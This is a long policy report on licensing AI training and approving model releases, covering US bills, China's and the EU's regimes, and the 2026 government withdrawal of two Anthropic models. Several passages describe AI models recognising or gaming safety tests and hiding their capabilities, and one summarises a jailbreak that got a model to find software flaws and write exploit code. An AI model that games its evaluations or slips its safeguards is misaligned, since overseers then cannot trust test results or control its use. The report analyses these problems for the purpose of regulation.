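- The September summary defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan and Roll Call, writing about the bill as introduced, mention only systems that exceed human performance. A model that equals a good human professional would be illegal under the first wording and probably legal under the second.
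- Both definitions have another branch, for systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary adds that this includes overthrowing or undermining the US government, which is a much lower bar.
- Roll Call reports a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.
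- MeriTalk has the pause lasting until Congress sets safety rules. In the sponsors' summary, it lasts until the new agency does.
- Wilkins gives the secretary total authority to define "advanced" AI, with a threshold that moves as the technology does. This may be compatible with Stan's figure, if 10^25 is the starting point and the secretary can change it later.
- Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports the pause on development but, for the period after it, mentions only federal approval before deployment. A reader of that report alone would not know that companies would also have to submit plans before development.

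Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In November, after the Democrats won their majority, Wilkins reported that the bill was gaining support, though moderate Democrats had not committed to it. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

Without a new law, a president could assemble only parts of a licensing system. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while President Biden's executive order was in force, considers the Defense Production Act the most promising source of authority. The Biden administration used it to make developers report on their training runs. In theory, a president could also use it to allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, but no administration has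 used the allocation power since the Cold War. The act also protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The memorandum suggests that AI companies could use this protection to agree on how fast to increase the size of their training runs.

### Finding an unlicensed run

A licensing requirement for training has little effect if a company can train without a licence unnoticed. How hard it is to hide a run depends mostly on the number of chips. A developer would need about 2,900 H100 chips to complete 10^25 operations in 100 days if the chips achieved 40 per cent of their rated speed, which is plausible for a large run. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, reaching the same capability will take a sixth as many chips each year. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including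 cooling and the rest of the server.

| Time from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 480 | 0.7 megawatts |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |

A model at the level of Anthropic's Fable 5 would need ten times as many chips and megawatts. Vladimir Nesov guessed that training such a model would take about 10^26 operations.

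Chip sales are the earliest clue. The US government requires licences to export advanced chips to China, so it has some record of what leaves the country. Export controls do not give it a record of sales between American companies, and a register of those would need new legislation. With a register, a buyer of 29,000 chips would be easy to spot, but an order for 480 would look like any medium-sized technology firm's, and 80 second-hand chips could be bought from several sellers.

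A cloud provider knows who is paying for its chips, how many the customer uses and for how long, and a long unbroken job on thousands of connected chips is conspicuous. A customer can split the work between providers or go abroad, although splitting one training run between distant sites slows it down. Neither step would be necessary once the run was small enough to fit in a data centre below ControlAI's threshold for a compute licence, where nobody would have a duty to check the customer's identity. By the table's figures, that would happen within two years.

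Electricity use can reveal an undeclared site if it is large. A 40-megawatt load needs a substantial grid connection, which the utility will know about, but a 0.1-megawatt load is comparable to a supermarket's. Electricity use reveals little about what a declared site is doing, because chips draw power whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

Inspections work best on companies the regulator already knows. An inspector can compare the logs with the number of chips in the building and ask about any missing hours. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that basic logging would not catch a company determined to cheat. Such a company could run the work on undeclared outside computers, or label research on a stronger model as something harmless. They believe further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. At a company with 100,000 H100s, 6 per cent is 6,000 chips,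 enough for two runs of 10^25 operations in 100 days. A good audit would expose a secret attempt to train a frontier model but could miss a run just above the threshold.

That leaves the staff, since a large run involves many people and any of them could report it. Some AI employees want tighter rules. Cappelletti quotes a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders bill. Heavy personal penalties give engineers a good reason to refuse to take part, but they also give those who have already taken part a reason to keep quiet, unless the law offers immunity to the first person who comes forward. As runs get smaller and AI agents do more of the work, only a few friends may need to keep the secret.

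None of these methods would reliably find an 80-chip run. Training a model more capable than any yet built will probably still take a large cluster, which the regulator has a good chance of finding. But a training licence can delay the spread of an existing ability by perhaps a few years.

### Incumbents, capture, rivals and definitions

Smith warns that complicated licensing could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. Delay contributes more to this problem than fees and paperwork, because anyone who can pay for a run of 10^25 operations can pay a lawyer. If H100s rent for $2 an hour, the run in the table costs about $14 million, and keeping the cluster reserved during a 100-day wait would cost as much again. An established company can use the chips to serve its customers in the meantime, but a start-up may have no customers. A deadline for the regulator's decision would therefore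 help more than a lower fee. The Sanders bill's pause on development is harder to defend against this objection, because companies that already have powerful models could presumably go on selling them while newcomers were unable to train a competitor.

The regulator might also come to serve the companies it oversees. ControlAI proposes to fund it from fees, which is how Congress partly funds the Food and Drug Administration. But the drug regulator has many fee payers, while a frontier AI regulator would have perhaps ten, and losing any one of them could leave it short of money. ControlAI's commissioners would serve staggered terms and come in roughly equal numbers from the two parties. This protects against control by one party but not by the industry, where expertise in AI is concentrated. The Sanders bill risks political control instead, because it gives the power to grant charters to a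 cabinet secretary, who answers to the president, and the president could use that power to reward friendly companies. Casar replies to such worries that the alternative is worse, because companies now set the rules according to their own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry".

The strongest political objection is that other countries would not wait. President Trump told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Casar acknowledges that some in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, called the ban "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and higher productivity. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and has called for a verifiable deal between the US and China, praised the sponsors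 but wanted something "more measured".

This objection is much stronger against a pause than against a licence. A licence with a deadline delays an American developer by a few weeks or months, and its security conditions protect the American lead by making models harder to steal. The pause has no end date. It would last until the government had staffed a department and written its rules, and Congress or a hostile president could prolong it by withholding money or nominees. The sponsors' answer is to seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls. Such a ban would require the US to verify what other countries are doing with their chips. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper that urges the government to start building this capacity for verification now, whatever strategy it later chooses. The government could reasonably begin by practising inspections at American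 data centres.

Vague definitions are a more serious problem for this bill than for licensing in general, because violating it can lead to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. The phrase "most domains or tasks" does not specify which tasks count, which human sets the standard or what score exceeds it. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president said it might be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that equals human reasoning. A prosecutor could argue that the September wording already covered Astra. The precursor characteristics are even vaguer, since any model that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive people.

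A precise list of tests would reduce the uncertainty, but developers could then train their models to stay just below the passing score. The sponsors can reply that the precise limit on the number of operations would settle most cases at first, and that the department's experts could refine the rest. Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill 2938), would start with testing. According to Congress Docket's summary, a Department of Energy programme would test advanced systems, partly in secret, and help Congress evaluate the risk of superintelligence before it decides what to forbid. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

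## Approving a model before release

Under release approval, a developer may train a model without permission but may not offer it to outsiders until an official has examined the evidence and approved the release. Most proposals borrow from how governments approve medicines.

### From medicines to models

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for AI approval, retells how American drug approval grew out of a poisoning. In 1937 a company sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline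 to 180 days and required trials to show that a drug works.

Today a company tests a compound on animals, then on growing numbers of people, and submits the results to the FDA. Reviewers there decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. They can refuse, ask for another trial or approve the drug with conditions. In 1998, for example, the FDA approved thalidomide under a programme that registered every prescriber, pharmacy and patient. Once a drug is on sale, the manufacturer must report bad reactions, and the FDA can change the label or withdraw its approval.

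In an AI version, the developer would submit the model, its own test results and a plan for offering it to users. Government testers would repeat the important tests and try to get past the safeguards. The regulator would approve a particular form of release, such as hosted access with a filter on certain biology questions. Open weights would need a separate decision, because a user who downloads a model can remove the filter. After release, the developer would report incidents, and the regulator could tighten the conditions or order the developer to take the model offline.

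### A full design

*Certified Safe* takes most of its proposed procedure from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft. The procedure would cover any model above a large compute threshold and would start before training, when the developer would need an authorisation much like a development licence. The developer's application would include a forecast of how the model's capabilities will progress.

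During training, the regulator and the developer would write two documents together. One, the certification basis, lists every requirement the model must meet before release. The other sets out an experiment for each requirement. When training ends, the experiments are run and the regulator checks the results against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues instructions for keeping the model safe after release and a deployment card, which states the legal conditions of release.

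The best feature of this design is that both sides agree on the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Suppose one requirement is that the model must not help a novice plan work with a dangerous pathogen. The experiment could give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, and the certification basis would state how large a difference between the groups counts as failure. A developer with a launch date approaching could not then argue that an alarming result was acceptable.

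It is hard to list the requirements a model should meet before release. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete set that would guarantee a model is ready, or reliable experiments for testing each requirement. Its three most urgent recommendations are to improve tests, begin defining readiness, and track compute better.

The FAA's safety record should also be read with care. *Certified Safe* credits American commercial aviation with only two deaths since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, and it leaves out crashes abroad. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the planes later crashed, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Boeing had made some flight-control software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not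 know how much it had changed. An AI regulator would face this problem constantly, because the products it reviewed would all be software.

### Where the drug comparison fails

Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, concludes that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. One difficulty is defining the product. A pill contains a fixed dose of a fixed molecule, whereas an AI company sells model weights together with instructions, filters and tools that it changes often. A regulator that approves only the weights will miss what the tools add, but one that approves every application will have thousands of cases to decide.

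Carpenter also points to deep uncertainty about harms, in which nobody can put a meaningful probability on them. Drug trials deal with ordinary uncertainty by counting. If a side effect strikes each patient with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a useful rule:

highest plausible *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below about one in 1,000. This estimate works because the patients in the trial resemble those who will later take the drug.

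An AI tester whose 3,000 requests for help with a weapon were all refused could calculate the same limit. But an attacker can make many requests and choose them deliberately. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The tester's limit also covers only dangers that somebody thought to test for.

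The risks of AI can also spread from one person or system to another, whereas a drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient, who can weigh them against the benefits. The victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped carry it out. Finally, Carpenter notes that many parties share the work of developing an AI system. One company may train a model, another retrain it and a third connect it to a hospital's records, so the law has to specify which of them needs approval and who is responsible for a failure.

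A model can do damage before release, through theft or an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, whereas an unapproved drug does little harm in a locked cabinet. Partly for this reason, *Certified Safe* starts at training. It also lists unapproved internal deployment among its main enforcement problems.

### Why a passed test may not hold

Updates are the most routine reason to review a model's approval again. A developer may change a hosted model every few weeks, and even a harmless-looking change can alter how it responds to dangerous requests. If every update needed a new approval, developers would put off fixing security flaws, but if no update needed one, the model in use would soon differ from the one that was approved.

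The FDA handles changes to approved drugs according to their likely effect. A manufacturer needs permission for a major change, can make some moderate ones after giving notice, and lists minor ones in an annual report. An AI regulator could do the same. It could let a developer tighten a filter at once, but require new tests before the developer gives the model control of a web browser or lets customers retrain it.

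A model can also become more dangerous without any update, because users can let it work for longer. The British institute AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that agents could complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best systems, this rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

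A regulator who tested only at the lower token budget would have greatly underestimated how well the model could hack when users paid for more tokens. At $10 per million tokens, for example, an attempt using 50 million tokens would cost $500, which is little to a criminal gang. If prices fell tenfold, the same attempt would cost $50, even though the approved model hadn't changed.

AISI found that on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work, as in programming and hacking. An approval test for those abilities should therefore raise the budget until the score stops rising, or report that it was still rising when the test ended. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones, so a regulator would have to repeat the test for each generation. An expiry date on the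 approval would account for falling computing prices, which make larger budgets more affordable.

The last problem is that a model may behave differently when it is tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions only then. Engineers programmed that deliberately, but an AI model could learn something similar in training. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. METR found that OpenAI's agents seemed to focus mainly on finding out how their evaluation was scored, which is also a problem for people who design tests.

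Testers can only partly check whether a model's test results reflect its real abilities and behaviour. They can disguise a test as ordinary work, or retrain a copy of the model on a dangerous task to see whether a low score reflected a lack of ability. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, but this works only for hosted access, where the provider can see what the model does.

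### China's filing system

China has had something close to release approval since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A service that is open to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The procedure is legally a filing, but it works as an approval because in practice a company waits for the CAC to accept the filing before it launches the service.

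The company tests its own model or hires someone to do it. It then sends the provincial office of the CAC an assessment report, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules it gives to the people who label its data. Officials can try the model themselves before the file goes to Beijing. A technical document of February 2024 set numerical pass marks:

- The company must check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 98 per cent must be acceptable.
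- It must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When it puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

The limit on wrongful refusals is sensible because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. A national standard with a similar structure replaced the document in November 2025.

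These tests mainly concern speech. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but set no pass mark for any of these. A pass mark of 90 per cent would make little sense for these risks, because one useful answer about a weapon may be enough to cause harm.

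By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, and by March 2025 the total was 346. An application that only connects to a model already on the list can usually go through a simpler local registration, much like the automatic approval ControlAI proposes for applications. Approval times vary, and companies now commonly plan for a wait of several months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after the first group of approvals.

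If a provider breaks the rules, the authorities can warn it, order corrections or suspend the service. The CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025. The campaign's targets included services that had skipped the filing. The Measures do not apply to research or internal use that offers nothing to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing.

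China's experience shows that a government can process hundreds of approvals without stopping its companies from competing. It is much weaker evidence that officials can recognise when a model could cause a catastrophe, because the approval process does little to check for this.

### The EU's duties without a licence

The European Union's AI Act lets a company release a general-purpose model without official approval, but it imposes duties on the provider. Since 2 August 2025, a provider whose model reaches the Act's compute threshold has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

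The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

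Under this system, lawful users do not have to wait, and the Commission does not need staff to clear harmless models. But the Commission has to build its case while people are already using the model, and its strongest power, a recall, cannot retrieve copies of open weights.

### What the US proposals would let the government block

The American proposals mostly fall between these two systems. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, appears at first to require approval. It would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even as open weights, unless the developer took part in the Department of Energy's tests and gave the department whatever it requested.

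But the bill sets no standard that a model must pass. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, and a developer that had cooperated could release the model however bad the report was. The bill also doesn't clearly require testing to finish before release. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements. The bill does address the problem of test behaviour, by calling for blind evaluations and counting a system's hiding of its true capabilities as a form of "scheming".

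The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let developers release models without prior approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a weapon or an escape from the developer's control.

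The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. Before a provisional order, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts no more than 45 days. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. Except for constitutional claims, courts can review only final orders, so a company could be bound by a provisional order for up to 45 days before a judge considered its case.

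An order could apply to particular users or purposes. The secretary could, for example, let security companies use a model that is unusually good at hacking but keep it from the public. An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, which would close the distillation gap for any model the secretary has already named.

The commerce secretary's power to stop a model has two serious weaknesses. First, it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but never lower it. By Anthropic's account, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below the threshold, so the secretary could not have stopped them. Second, officials are not guaranteed time to study an open-weight model before anyone can download it, because the developer only has to publish a safety report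 by the time it deploys the model. Large developers would also send regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these would not guarantee officials enough time to study a particular model either.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit other authorities. States could not require their own approval before release on grounds of catastrophic risk. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure. This would replace improvised pressure with written reasons and court review, though an administration could try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason for the restriction.

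The Senate draft might go further. According to a Reuters report recounted in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Those two points determine whether the draft amounts to release approval. It would if every advanced model had to wait for a government test, but it would be another emergency power to block releases if officials could act only on evidence that came their way.

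The draft would also override state AI laws. In a letter of 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied organisations asked the Senate to let states go beyond the federal rules (ARI, 2026). They also wanted mandatory, independent evaluation before a model is used internally as well as before it is released.

| Proposal | What would stop a release | If the government does nothing | Latest known status |
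|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer's refusal to join the tests or hand over materials | A cooperating developer may release | Introduced 29 September 2025; not enacted as of February 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | An order based on imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may release | In House committees since 23 July 2026 |
| Senate draft | A government judgement that the model is unsafe | Undecided | No published text; talks at a standstill on 29 September 2026 |

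LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), records no action since the bill was referred to committee. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, had pushed for a committee session in September to amend it, and wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In the Senate, Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

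Like the Sanders bill, the two bills already introduced will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Three House members are preparing an alternative, a broad bipartisan safety bill, and announced its outline on 19 November in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The White House has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Its June 2026 order expressly rejected mandatory licensing and preclearance, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

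## How the United States controlled releases in 2026

While Congress debated these bills, the Trump administration was already controlling releases. In June 2026 it used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch, and OpenAI held back three others at its request. No statute specifically gave officials power over AI releases. Both actions came within weeks of an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

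### Executive Order 14409

Mythos, the model Anthropic restricted in April, had alarmed officials with its skill at finding software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), in which he asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had called for 90 days.

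The order gave several departments 60 days to set up a review. They had to create a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide what result made a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model next.

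The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although some press accounts describe them as a wait before general release. It sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so a developer could follow every step and still keep the public waiting for much longer than 30 days.

The government's test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be reviewed if it were mediocre at hacking. Because the threshold is classified, developers cannot tell on their own whether a model is covered. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warned that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public, and might use the review to extract concessions.

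The order did not mention CAISI. A source told Axios' *AI+ Government* that CAISI had recently announced new testing agreements but had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. Despite its omission from the order, CAISI was still testing OpenAI's next model a month later.

The disclaimer also offers limited protection. It states only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could use export law ten days later without breaching the order. A third states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that felt coerced could not sue based on the disclaimer.

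### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, the company received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The directive took effect immediately, and that night Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

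The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under that act, the Commerce Department can send a company a private "is-informed" letter to notify it that a particular export requires a licence from then on. The department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

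If Just Security is right, the government did impose a licence requirement in the strict sense, on sharing two models with foreigners. But the power it used was an awkward fit, because Just Security describes it as covering activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and this dispute was about software flaws. The directive was also unprecedented in breadth, covering every foreigner in the world. It probably reached people inside the United States because American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States.

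The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and have it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated the work with other models, and that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

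Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence suggests that the technique gave attackers almost nothing new.

The government's better argument is that on 12 June nobody could rule out a more serious bypass after the first. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept Fable's users from using the same abilities. A few days without the models would have done far less harm than a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

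This reasoning supports a short suspension while testers examine the evidence. It does not explain why the ban applied only to foreigners, or why officials gave Anthropic their evidence only verbally when the company needed the details to fix the problem. Anthropic replied that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop almost all new releases. That would be true if the government applied that standard to every company, but the directive set no standard for other companies.

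The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help with the testing and a large amount of computing power. Anthropic presented these commitments as partly existing practice and partly its own proposals. A licensing authority would probably have required similar commitments as a condition of the licence.

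### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off American customers. The company did so because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

An ordinary account doesn't establish a user's citizenship. It contains a name, an email address and perhaps a payment card, and the provider can also see roughly where the user's device is unless the user hides it. A check based on location would admit a French engineer in Texas and turn away an American student in Paris. Checking passports would also misclassify some users if the directive followed ordinary export rules, which treat permanent residents of the United States like citizens.

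People who use Claude through a business are even harder to check. A company that builds a product on Claude sends requests on behalf of its own users, whom Anthropic doesn't deal with directly, and many customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Each company in the chain would have to check its own customers or users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls.

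Letting a foreigner through is also a worse error for the provider than turning away an American, because it breaks export law rather than just losing a sale. A cautious company will therefore accept turning away a great many Americans. With no check available that Friday evening, shutting out everyone was the only way to be sure of complying.

Nationality would have been a poor test of danger even with better checks. The directive let American criminals keep using the model, and Amazon's technique would have worked as well for them as for foreign ones. The ban also excluded British security teams and any foreign staff at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating AI companies and formerly advised the Trump administration, called the directive "cartoonish" and pointed out that the same administration favoured exporting advanced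 chips to China. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the directive would push Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China.

The partial return on 26 June was easier to administer because the government approved organisations rather than individuals. American employers already have to record the citizenship or immigration status of each new worker, so an approved company could enforce a nationality rule on its own staff if it had to. This is manageable for 100 organisations but would not be for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

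### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

In June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to offer its next models only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

OpenAI agreed and opened a preview of three GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

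Accounts of how officials chose the companies differ in emphasis. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI merely notified the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear each customer. In practice, OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. Nobody published the grounds on which officials might object to a name.

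The security case rested mainly on Sol. In OpenAI's tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, but acknowledged that tests could not cover every way of combining the model with other tools. On one hacking benchmark, Sol roughly matched the earlier Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens.

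There was less reason to hold back Terra, which OpenAI described as about as capable as the already public GPT-5.5 at half the price. All three models had improved at hacking, so officials may have wanted to test the whole family. But a rule with a published threshold might have let OpenAI sell Terra and Luna while testing of Sol continued.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The White House objected to the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the timing and scope of a release were entirely the company's decision, according to the official. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had received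 a green light. Sam Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, who included the commerce and treasury secretaries.

### A secret framework and a public accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered, who could read it, and whether a developer that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety testing because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

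Some secrecy is reasonable. If officials published the questions in a hacking test, developers could train their models on them and adversaries could learn what worries the government. These reasons do not apply to procedural details, such as the deadline for the government's answer or the name of the official who makes the decision. On 9 September, a coalition of about 30 groups, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, made a similar distinction in a letter to the president. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that the government might withhold some parts of the framework but asked it to publish the standards and structure. The letter warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, since they could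 not prepare for rules they had never seen.

The next arrangement was public but did not control releases. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it calls for:

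- Internal controls would monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
- A company team would check that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would check them again.
- An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

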